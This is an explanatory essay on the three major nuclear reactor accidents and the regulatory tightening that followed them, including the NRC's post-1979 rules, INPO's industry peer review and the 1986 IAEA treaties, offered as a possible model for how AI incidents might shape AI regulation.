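# Nuclear accidents and the step-by-step tightening of safety rules, as a model for AI incidents

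## What a regulatory ratchet is, and how reactors were regulated before 1979

Nuclear reactors have supplied electricity since the 1950s, and three accidents stand out. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its fuel melted. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power supply at Fukushima Daiichi, on the Japanese coast, and three reactors melted down. Governments tightened reactor safety rules after each accident. Over the same decades they signed treaties and opened their plants to foreign experts, but the reactors stayed under national and private control.

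This history interests people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) because they wonder whether AI incidents could have a similar effect. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, lists all three accidents among events from other technologies that activists used to press for new policy. In debates about AI, such an event is often called a warning shot, meaning an incident that does visible but limited harm and shows that worse is possible. Some writers use the term only for a global catastrophe. How well the comparison holds depends on how much of the tightening the accidents caused and how much of it lasted.

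### Rules that tighten and stay tight

A regulatory ratchet, named after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction, is a pattern in which rules tighten after each shock and do not return to their earlier level. Bardach and Kagan used the term as a chapter title in *Going by the Book* (1982), their study of unreasonable regulation and inflexible enforcement. A year later, DeLong wrote in *Repealing Rules* that regulation had tended to be a one-way ratchet for almost fifty years, though he thought the mood was starting to change.

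Robert Higgs, an economic historian, developed the idea more fully in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of how the American government grew through two world wars and the Great Depression. He divided each episode into five stages: ordinary growth, a sudden expansion, a plateau, a retrenchment, and ordinary growth again. The retrenchment is incomplete, so government ends up larger than it was before the crisis and larger than it would have been if its old rate of growth had continued. Higgs attributed this to the agencies and legal precedents a crisis leaves behind, and to changes in what people regard as a normal use of state power. He also distinguished growth in scale from growth in scope. A regulator grows in scale when it sends twice as many inspectors to make the same checks, and in scope when it starts to judge how a company trains its staff after previously checking only pipes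 and pumps.

Lee (2019), in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, an article about American health care, uses incentives to explain why rules tend to stay in place. A new rule creates people who gain from it, lawyers who help them claim the gains, and suppliers who profit. All of them will defend it, as will the officials who wrote it. The people who lose are numerous, but each loses only a little, and most never trace the loss to the rule. If the rule works badly, their complaints are more likely to produce another rule than a repeal.

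Reactors fit this account only partly. Their operators are few, large and well informed, and Coglianese and Kagan (2007), in *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, expect such industries to block or soften new rules, because the costs fall on a handful of firms while the benefits are spread over millions of people who have trouble organising. But an American electricity company in the 1970s could usually recover its approved costs from customers through regulated prices, which spread the costs over many people, as in Lee's account. We cannot tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

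In a regulatory ratchet, a society adds rules after every disaster and removes none after a long quiet spell. The economist Robin Hanson argued that such a society's rules can only grow, so it might as well adopt the strict ones today. *Does Regulation Always Tighten?*, a post on the blog The Incidental Economist, accepts his logic but rejects the premise that rules are never loosened, because special interests weaken them in some fields. Erosion is the weakening of rules or their enforcement in the years between accidents.

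*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* finds a one-way ratchet after repeated financial crises, and attributes the difficulty of repeal to American checks and balances, which protect existing law. Two of the three reactor accidents happened under quite different constitutions, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the theory abroad.

### What makes an accident count

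A disaster does not change rules by itself, but it can put a problem on the agenda of the public and officials at the same time. Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm that does this a focusing event, a term John Kingdon coined in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his loose description of a "crisis or disaster that comes along to call attention to the problem". He also included powerful symbols and the personal experiences of policymakers.

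Thomas Birkland, a co-author of that article, had tightened the definition in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He kept the word "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will get. Three Mile Island and Fukushima meet every condition. Chernobyl fits the last condition less well, because the Soviet government kept the news from its own public for two days. DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 does not qualify, because experts had expected a pandemic and this one unfolded over months.

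Accidents draw attention more easily than they change rules. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, compared natural disasters with industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate a field. Interest groups then mobilise, some to spread the issue and others to contain it. School shootings in the United States dominate the agenda but seldom change the law, whereas the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. According to the research that DeLeo and colleagues review, reform tends to require experience accumulated over several events. They also warn that a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned anything, since many laws only send more money to existing programmes. *Policy Shock* (2017), a comparison of responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial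 crises, found that responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to new institutions and stricter standards. Counting the laws passed after an accident will therefore overstate its effect.

### Three quantities

Deciding whether a series of accidents forms a ratchet requires three facts about it. Let $R$ be the strictness of the rules in force, including their enforcement.

- **The step**, $S_n$: how much $R$ rises in the years after accident number $n$, beyond the rise that would have come anyway.
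- **Erosion**, $E_n$: how much of that gain disappears before the next accident.
- **The trend in the steps**: whether $S_{n+1}$ is smaller than $S_n$.

A ratchet requires each step in tightening the rules to be larger than the erosion that follows it ($E_n < S_n$). If erosion cancels the whole step, the rules only swing back and forth. The ratchet also stalls if the steps shrink towards zero, even when there is little erosion.

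The steps could shrink for two reasons, and their sizes alone don't show which one applies. People may have grown used to accidents, an effect called numbing that *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* discusses in connection with Covid-19. Or the earlier rules may have closed the worst gaps and left less to do. There is also no single measure of $R$. Counts of rules, compliance costs and inspection records each measure part of it, and they can move in different directions. The three large accidents are also harder to compare because they happened in three countries, and an accident may produce a big step at home and a small one elsewhere.

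### How a reactor fails

A power reactor makes heat to drive a turbine. Most designs use uranium fuel, in ceramic pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Operators keep the reaction steady, so that each split leads on average to one more, partly with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Inserting all the rods normally stops the chain reaction within seconds.

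A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive and release energy as they decay. This decay heat is about 7 percent of full power at the moment of shutdown, between 1 and 2 percent an hour later, and around half a percent after a day. In a large reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than twenty tonnes of water an hour. Pumps have to keep water moving over the fuel for days, and they need electricity.

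If the water runs low, the fuel heats up and the metal tubes holding it react with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat. Eventually the fuel melts. Overheating that melts or breaks reactor fuel is called core damage, and safety rules aim mainly to prevent it. In case it happens anyway, most reactors stand inside a containment, a sealed structure of steel and thick concrete meant to hold in the radioactive material.

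At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, decay heat damaged the reactors after the chain reaction had stopped, while at Chernobyl the chain reaction itself ran out of control. *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the designers of Chernobyl's reactor type left out a containment because it would have been colossal. The containment at Three Mile Island kept in almost all the radioactive material. Those at Fukushima leaked, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings around them.

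Governments rate such events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which has seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Three Mile Island is rated 5. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7, although Japanese regulators estimated the release from Fukushima at about a tenth of Chernobyl's. The scale dates from 1990, so Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were rated years after they happened.

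AI Impacts describes the harm from Three Mile Island as too small to measure. The accident was rated level 5 on INES because the core was wrecked, and the scale takes account of damage inside a plant as well as harm outside it. So an accident can rank high on the scale, and alarm a country, without an identifiable victim.

### Regulation on the eve of 1979

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics saw the conflict of interest early, and in 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory duties to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. This was four years before Three Mile Island, and no major accident had prompted the change. Japan kept regulation and promotion in one ministry until Fukushima. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan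 all lacked an independent regulator when they licensed the reactors that later failed, although the NRC had taken over before the American reactor started up.

American regulators licensed reactors against a design basis, the set of faults and natural events that a reactor had to be built to withstand. The main fault considered was a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Applicants had to show by calculation that emergency cooling would protect the core after such a break, even if one safety component also failed. A plant that passed such tests was considered safe. The calculations mostly left out longer sequences of failures, such as several small faults combined with an operator's mistake. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island later criticised this focus on large accidents at the expense of minor equipment failures.

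These rules were already growing stricter. In 1970 the AEC adopted a procedure for ordering backfits, safety changes to reactors that it had already licensed. In 1971 it issued general design criteria for new plants, and a federal court required it to weigh each plant's environmental effects. In January 1974, after long public hearings, it limited the temperature that fuel tubes could reach in a loss of cooling to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius). In 1975 the NRC put numbers on the principle now known as ALARA, that radiation doses should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limit.

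Accidents played some part in regulation even before 1979. In March 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled much of the cooling equipment for one reactor, but the core was not damaged. The NRC issued stricter guidance on fire protection in 1976 and turned it into a binding rule in November 1980. A count of the rules issued after Three Mile Island would therefore include one that came from this much smaller event.

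Most of the tightening, however, was not caused by any single event. Coglianese and Kagan explain the general growth of regulation in these decades by the strength of the environmental, labour and civil rights movements, by electoral competition, and by people tolerating less risk as they became richer and better educated. All of these pressures applied to reactors. AI Impacts credits Three Mile Island with reinforcing rules that were already tightening, and adds that companies had by then cancelled many planned plants. Only the tightening beyond this trend can be attributed to the accident, and it is smaller than the list of new rules after 1979 suggests.

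Before 1979 there were few binding international safety rules to tighten. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body founded in 1957, had binding agreements under which its inspectors checked that states did not divert nuclear material to weapons. It had no comparable power over safety. It published safety standards and sent advisers to states that asked for them, but it could insist on its standards only in projects that it assisted. Everything else fell under national responsibility, the principle that the state where a reactor is located is responsible for its safety.

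After an accident, a government could choose among four kinds of response. A national rule binds the operators in one country, where a regulator can enforce it. A treaty, usually called a convention in nuclear matters, binds only the states that ratify it. Peer review brings in experts from other plants or states, who inspect and advise but cannot punish. Pooled ownership would place reactors under several states jointly or under an international body, as a 1946 American plan had proposed for the most dangerous nuclear activities. In early 1979, reactor safety rested almost entirely on national rules.

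## Three Mile Island: new American rules and inspection by rival operators (1979–1988)

The Three Mile Island plant stands on a river island ten miles from Harrisburg, the capital of Pennsylvania. Its second reactor had been in commercial service for only three months when it failed. The trouble began in ordinary pumps in a part of the plant that handled no radioactive water.

### A valve that stayed open

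In a reactor of this type, water flows through the core under such high pressure that it carries off heat without boiling. It then passes through steam generators, where its heat boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but the core went on producing decay heat, and the pressure of the water around it rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident*, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water.

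A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the electrical signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, because the designers had assumed that the vessel would always be full. They relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that keeps the pressure steady. That level was rising because steam forming in the core pushed water up towards the open valve at the top of the tank, while the reactor drained.

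The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam they could lose control of the pressure. So less than five minutes into the accident they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and were replacing the lost water. Over the next hour and a half the main coolant pumps began to shake, and the operators turned them off. The water fell below the top of the fuel, which overheated and started to melt. At 6:22 a.m. the staff closed a second valve on the same line and stopped the leak, but they did not know how bad the damage was. Years later, workers lowered cameras into the vessel and found that about half of the core had melted.

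Very little radioactive material escaped. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, against about 6 for a chest X-ray. The largest possible dose at the edge of the site was below 100 millirem, roughly what people there receive from natural sources in a year. Public alarm was out of proportion to these doses. Two days after the accident the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people of all ages left. In *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarised the health studies as finding that the accident had a negligible effect on people's physical health but demoralised them.

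### The warning from Ohio

Almost the same sequence had occurred eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 its relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power. After about twenty minutes an operator worked out what was wrong and closed the second valve, and the fuel was unharmed.

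In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and he asked the company to give its customers clearer instructions. The company sent none before the accident at Three Mile Island. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had worried about Davis-Besse for months, took his concerns to two of the NRC's commissioners six days before the accident.

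Dunn and Creswell understood the event, but nobody was obliged to act on it. Babcock & Wilcox did not have to tell its customers, and the customers had no routine way of telling one another. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012), a survey of how the industry responds to accidents, reports that this kind of valve had failed in eleven other instances without the news spreading. It also finds that all three major reactor accidents had precursors, often in another country. In Birkland's terms, Davis-Besse was not a focusing event, because it did no visible harm and the public never heard of it.

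### The Kemeny Commission

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a twelve-person commission to investigate it. The commission, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, reported at the end of October 1979 and made 44 recommendations.

The commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, since the core would have survived if they had left the emergency pumps running. But it blamed the people who had trained and equipped them. More than a hundred alarms had sounded in the control room in the first minutes, and the operators had no way to tell the important ones from the rest. The written procedures were confusing, and the training barely covered slow leaks of this kind. Blandford and May note that a separate inquiry for the NRC, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, disputed whether operator error was even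 a major cause.

The commission found that the sheer volume of NRC requirements had led companies to concentrate on proving compliance and to assume that a plant which complied was safe. Blandford and May quote Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer and member of the commission, who thought this work had led to complacency. A regulatory ratchet that only adds requirements after an accident could therefore make the rules stricter without making plants much safer. The commission wanted the industry to set higher standards of its own, and it wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator.

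Carter did not go that far. His 1980 plan, which GAO endorsed, gave the NRC's chairman much more power to manage the agency but left policy to all five commissioners. Much of what the investigators said in 1979 was already known in Washington, but the accident made it urgent. GAO said its own reports had identified many of the same problems before the accident.

### From findings to binding requirements

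The NRC began issuing instructions within days. *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), sent eight days after the accident, listed six human, design and mechanical failures. One was that someone had left both backup lines to the steam generators closed, which the operators discovered eight minutes into the accident. In May the NRC formed a team of engineers and scientists, which published its first recommendations in July. The *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* describes the team's work. The NRC told the plants' owners to expect 20 new licensing requirements and three changes to regulations, in two stages over 16 months. Meanwhile it stopped issuing operating licences for new plants and did not grant another full-power licence until August 1980.

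The longer list took another year. At the end of October 1980 the NRC gathered every requirement it had approved because of the accident into one document, NUREG-0737. A NUREG is a staff report with no legal force of its own, so the NRC made the requirements binding by writing them, as backfits, into orders and the plants' licences.

Some of them closely matched what had gone wrong in the accident. Plants had to install an indicator showing the actual position of the relief valve, and instruments that would warn of too little water over the core. The backup feedwater pumps had to start automatically, and control rooms had to display their flow. From January 1980 each shift needed an adviser with engineering training, whose job was to work out what was happening instead of operating the controls. The NRC also raised the pass mark in its operator examinations from 70 to 80 percent, and in 1987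 it gave every plant until 1991 to have access to a simulator that behaved like its own control room.

Changes to control rooms took longer. *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements*, a supplement to NUREG-0737 that Darrell Eisenhut of the NRC sent to the plants' owners in December 1982, also required each company to review the whole layout of its control room and install a display showing the few measurements that matter most in an emergency in one place.

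Emergency planning rules expanded the most. Before the accident, a plant could get a licence even if the surrounding towns had no approved emergency plan. A rule of August 1980 required companies and local governments to prepare for direct exposure within about ten miles of a plant and for contaminated food and water within about fifty. Operators had to be able to alert officials within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. A second federal agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, judged the plans for the area outside the plant site and took part in the drills.

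Enforcement also became stricter. The NRC had placed its first resident inspectors, who live near a plant and work only there, under a 1977 authorisation. After the accident it expanded the programme until each plant had at least two. The campaign group TMIA (Three Mile Island Alert) records that the NRC sought the maximum legal fine, $155,000, from the plant's operator. The clean-up eventually cost about $1 billion. In 1980 Congress raised the maximum penalty for each violation from $5,000 to $100,000.

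*The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned*, a 1985 GAO review, found that companies had completed 84 percent of the required tasks at the 51 plants for which GAO had data. It also noted that the NRC gave priority to the items that promised the most safety in the shortest time and at the lowest cost, which suggests that the remaining 16 percent were on average slower, more expensive or less useful. GAO asked the NRC to report to Congress on the rest, and in 1989 the NRC's own ten-year review, *The status of recommendations of the President's Commission on the accident*, still listed unfinished work. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, is harsher, accusing the NRC of letting serious safety problems fester for years and deferring to the industry for nearly two decades. The two judgements differ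 in scope, since GAO counted tasks from one list and the watchdog group looked at how the NRC handled problems in general.

It is harder to say how much of the tightening was due to the accident. The NRC's list of "major changes" since 1979 includes fire protection, which it had been tightening since the Browns Ferry fire, and resident inspectors, whom it had started to send out before the accident. It also includes regular meetings of senior managers about the worst-performing plants, which followed another loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse in 1985. The case is strongest for the new attention to operators, control rooms and emergency plans, which regulators had mostly neglected before the accident and took up within months of it.

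The NRC loosened one of the new rules within the decade. Because a plant now needed a workable emergency plan for the surrounding area, a local government could try to block it by refusing to take part. Suffolk County, New York, did this in 1983 to stop the nearly finished Shoreham plant on Long Island. In 1987 the NRC amended the rule so that it could approve a plan written by the company alone, on the assumption that officials would help in a real emergency. Shoreham never entered commercial service, but the amendment helped the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire get its licence in 1990. From 1985 the NRC also had to show that most new backfits were worth their cost.

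### How INPO inspects its own members

The NRC could check whether a plant met its requirements, but it was less able to judge whether a company was well run, and before 1979 it had largely left that to the companies. Soon after the accident, utility executives began planning an organisation of their own, and in December 1979 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company with a nuclear plant joined and paid fees to fund it.

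INPO's first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. He had served under Hyman Rickover, who built the US Navy's reactor programme, and the industry hoped to match the navy's safety record. Blandford and May write that before the accident many executives treated a nuclear plant like any other power station and cared mainly about its output. Wilkinson's staff expected chief executives to know what happened in their control rooms.

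Every eighteen months to two years, INPO typically sends a team of fifteen or more people to inspect a plant for about two weeks, in what it calls an evaluation. Some are INPO employees and others are on loan from rival companies, so a shift supervisor from one plant may watch the night shift at another. The team compares what it sees with INPO's written objectives, which describe good practice and go beyond the legal minimum. It then presents its findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, who must respond with a plan for each problem. The next team checks whether the company carried out those plans.

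Since the mid-1980s INPO has also given each plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5. It tells each company its own grade but does not make the grades public. Once a year, it brings the chief executives together and shows them in a closed session how the plants compare. An executive whose plant has a bad grade must then face others whose own businesses would suffer if his reactor melted down.

INPO tried to close the gap that Davis-Besse had exposed. Its staff collect fault reports from every member, pick out the serious ones, and send the other members a description and a list of changes to make. Inspection teams later check whether each plant made the changes. INPO also accredits training programmes, and in 1985 the NRC decided to rely on this accreditation instead of writing its own training regulation. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had told the NRC to issue binding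 requirements, and the NRC did so in 1993.

INPO's grades have some effect on utilities' finances. After the shutdown at Three Mile Island left its owners buying replacement electricity at great expense, the utilities set up a mutual insurer in 1980, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover such costs. It requires its members to belong to INPO. Insurers use INPO's ratings to set premiums, and according to Blandford and May the financial community uses them to assess utility stocks, although the ratings are officially confidential.

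### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, was the hardest test of this arrangement in its first decade. INPO had criticised the management of the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, for years, but the company had not fixed the problems. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both working reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

After the shutdown, INPO helped bring about a change in the company's leadership, which it had not managed before. Executives from other utilities examined the company's recovery plan and found it inadequate because it dealt with the operators and left the corporate managers in place. In January 1988 Zack Pate, Wilkinson's successor, wrote to the company and bluntly condemned its leadership. The letter became public, and within months the chief executive retired and the president resigned. The NRC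 fined the company $1.25 million that summer, by far its largest fine until then, and let the first reactor restart in 1989.

### Were the companies hostages of each other?

The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on interviews inside the industry. He argued that after Three Mile Island every utility understood that an accident at any plant could ruin them all, because the public and the NRC would punish the whole industry for it. Even the best companies therefore had a direct interest in how safely the worst one ran its plants. In Rees's view, this fear led competitors to form a community that set standards and shamed companies that fell short of them.

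A rough calculation shows how much of INPO this can explain. Suppose that a safety programme costs $c$ a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident at one plant by $\Delta p$. An accident would cost the owner $L$ and each of $n$ other companies $K$. The owner will resist the programme, and the industry as a whole will want it, whenever

$$\Delta p \cdot L \;<\; c \;<\; \Delta p\,(L + nK).$$

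Suppose a safety programme costs $500,000 a year and lowers the annual risk of an accident by one in ten thousand. If an accident would cost the owner $2 billion and fifty other companies $200 million each, the programme is worth $200,000 a year to the owner and $1.2 million a year to the industry as a whole. The other companies therefore have a good reason to send inspectors. Their potential losses give the owner no extra reason to obey those inspectors, however, so the inspectors need some way to penalise the owner.

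Peach Bottom fits this reading well. The fear of a second accident was as strong in 1985 as in 1988, but INPO's criticism did not move the company's leaders until the NRC had closed the plant. Rees did not deny this reading. He describes the NRC as the gorilla in the closet, because INPO persuades more easily when everyone knows the NRC may step in if persuasion fails.

The industry's record improved, but it is hard to credit this to fear alone. Emergency shutdowns, which strain the equipment, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. Shutdowns also cost the owner money, so even a company indifferent to other operators would have wanted fewer of them. Blandford and May find that operators adopted measures that made plants run better, such as standard procedures, more often than measures that cost money immediately to prevent an uncertain disaster, such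 as flood defences. INPO worked mostly on the first kind, which served both safety and the operators' own interests.

After the gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies also feared for their shared reputation. In 1988 they adopted a common code called Responsible Care, which had no outside inspectors and no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared the companies' pollution records and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Both industries feared a shared fate, but only the nuclear industry had inspections backed by the threat of penalties. Any proposal for an AI equivalent of INPO has to account for that difference.

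### Secrecy and the borrowed threat

Critics have objected most to INPO's secrecy. People living near Peach Bottom had no way of knowing that the industry's inspectors had long thought the plant badly managed. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group, sued for INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material.

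Defenders such as Blandford and May reply that engineers will not criticise one another frankly if their remarks may end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. They call INPO a well-balanced combination of transparency and privacy, since actual incidents and operating results do become public. The NRC also published its own periodic assessments of each plant from the early 1980s. This is a fair answer as long as the public assessments are good, but where the regulator misses a problem, the only warning is INPO's private grade, which the people at risk cannot read.

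The second objection is that INPO can neither close a plant nor fine one. The usual reply is that it does a different job from the NRC. An NRC inspector needs a violation to act on, while an INPO team of people who run reactors themselves can tell a chief executive that his managers are weak. This reply holds only while the regulator is strong. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving three-eighths of an inch of steel lining to hold in the water. Blandford and May call this a management failure by the company, the NRC and INPO alike. The operators' shared interest in avoiding an accident did not make up for lax oversight by both bodies.

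### What stayed undone abroad

Outside the United States, the accident led to advice but very few binding rules. Some governments acted on their own. Sweden required its plants to have filtered vents, which can relieve the pressure in a containment while trapping most of the radioactive material. The NRC never required them of American plants. Other governments were reassured by the differences between their plants and American ones. According to Blandford and May, foreign engineers commonly respond to an accident by saying that they do not build their reactors that way, or do not operate them that way.

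International bodies worked on sharing experience between countries. In 1980 the Nuclear Energy Agency, whose members were mostly Western states, set up a system for reporting incidents among its members, which the IAEA extended to other countries in 1983. The IAEA also created a peer review program, the Operational Safety Review Team, in which about a dozen experts from several countries spend some three weeks at a plant and compare its operation with international practice. The first team went to the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983. A team comes only if the government invites it, and no annual meeting of rival operators or insurer presses the plant to follow its advice. By early 1986 teams had visited only a handful of countries.

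The IAEA's members also considered what states owe one another when radiation crosses a border. The only multilateral treaty on emergency help was a 1963 agreement between the IAEA and four Nordic countries. Groups of experts drafted two sets of voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA published in January 1984 and January 1985. The first set out the terms on which a state might request and receive help after an accident, such as who would direct the foreign teams and who would pay. The second described which events a state should report to its neighbours, what information to give, and how neighbouring countries might plan together. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded fifteen months after the second set was published, no general treaty obliged the Soviet Union to notify other countries.

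## Chernobyl: two treaties in five months (1986–1988)

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was the fourth at a plant about 130 kilometres north of Kyiv. The first international account of the accident was the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1 after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which wrote it. The group later corrected parts of it in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7.

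### A reactor that sped up when its water boiled

The Soviet Union built this type of reactor, the RBMK, only on its own territory. The core was a stack of graphite seven metres high and almost twelve across. More than 1,600 vertical tubes ran through it, holding the fuel and cooling water.

Uranium splits most readily when slow neutrons hit it. In most Western reactors the cooling water also slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK the graphite slowed the neutrons, and the water mainly absorbed them. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the chain reaction grew stronger and the extra heat made more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. At high power other effects offset it, but below about a fifth of full power they did not.

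The control rods also had a fault. Most of them had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When an operator pulled such a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down again, the graphite pushed that water aside and briefly strengthened the chain reaction in the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, and in the wrong conditions an emergency shutdown could at first raise the reactor's power.

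### The test

On 25 April 1986 the staff prepared to shut the reactor down for maintenance and to run a test during the shutdown. They wanted to know whether a turbine, still spinning after a power failure, could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Electrical engineers had devised the test, and the plant treated it as an electrical matter that did not affect the reactor's safety.

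The electricity grid's controller delayed the shutdown, and the reactor ran at half power for about eleven hours. Shortly after midnight its output fell almost to nothing. The operators withdrew nearly all the control rods but could raise the output only to 200 megawatts of heat. The plan called for at least 700, but they went ahead with the test.

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April the operators cut the steam to the turbine. The pumps slowed, more of the water boiled, and the power began to rise. About 36 seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Soviet experts calculated that the power then reached a hundred times its normal maximum within four seconds. The fuel burst, and a steam explosion lifted the reactor's cover, which weighed at least a thousand tonnes, and tore open every cooling tube. A second explosion followed two or three seconds later.

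Firefighters put out the fires on the roofs by five in the morning, but the graphite in the core kept burning. Helicopters dropped about 5,000 tonnes of sand, clay, lead and boron on it. This seemed to work for several days, but then the radioactive releases rose again because the material also trapped heat. The releases fell sharply only after 5 May. By the Soviet count, 31 plant workers and emergency staff died and 135,000 people had to leave their homes.

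### Forsmark

The Soviet government told neither its neighbours nor the IAEA about the accident. On the morning of Monday 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant some 1,100 kilometres away. The managers suspected a leak at their own plant and sent most of the staff home. Other Swedish stations then reported similar readings, and the wind direction indicated a source in the Soviet Union. Officials in Moscow told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement a few sentences long.

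The delay left less time to protect people. Iodine tablets protect the thyroid best when people take them before they breathe in or swallow radioactive iodine, or within a few hours afterwards. Poland learned of the cloud from its own instruments and started handing out iodine on 29 April, after the contaminated air had arrived.

### From Forsmark to Vienna

On 5 May the leaders of the seven largest Western economies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a treaty that would require states to report nuclear accidents. On 9 May, while IAEA head Hans Blix was in Moscow, the Soviet government agreed to share what it knew. In a televised speech about the accident on 14 May, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international system for the safe development of nuclear power. A week later the IAEA's governing board called a review meeting on the accident and set up a group to draft two treaties.

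The group, with experts from 62 countries, worked from 21 July to 15 August. From 25 to 29 August, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov described the accident to more than 500 specialists in Vienna, in far more detail than most had expected. On 26 September, a special session of the IAEA's members adopted the two treaties, one on notifying other countries early of a nuclear accident and the other on helping a state that has had a nuclear accident or another radiological emergency. States began signing both the same day. The notification treaty took effect on 27 October and the assistance treaty in February 1987.

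### Why five months were enough

The drafters already had the IAEA's voluntary guidelines from 1984 and 1985, but those texts alone do not explain why the treaties came when they did. In the drafting record in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the American expert said that his government had made a proposal as early as 1981, but that other states had not been ready until the last few months.

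Chernobyl's fallout gave dozens of governments the same complaint, whereas Three Mile Island had exposed nobody abroad. The Soviet leadership, which had the most to answer for, chose to cooperate. Governments that ran reactors also had a reason to hurry. Italy's expert told the group that his country would find it hard to go on developing nuclear power without public support.

The treaties also required little of governments. Brazil's expert was pleased that they would cost his government nothing, and the American expert was pleased that they gave the IAEA no automatic claim to more money. Neither treaty regulated how a country built or ran its reactors, and the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the special session, reaffirmed national responsibility. These light requirements cannot have been decisive either, since a similar treaty would have required just as little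 in 1985. They do help explain why these two treaties came first and why a binding treaty on reactor safety itself took until 1994.

### What the notification treaty requires

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the treaty's 17 short articles. Article 1 creates a duty to report an accident that has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The treaty sets no numerical threshold for that significance.

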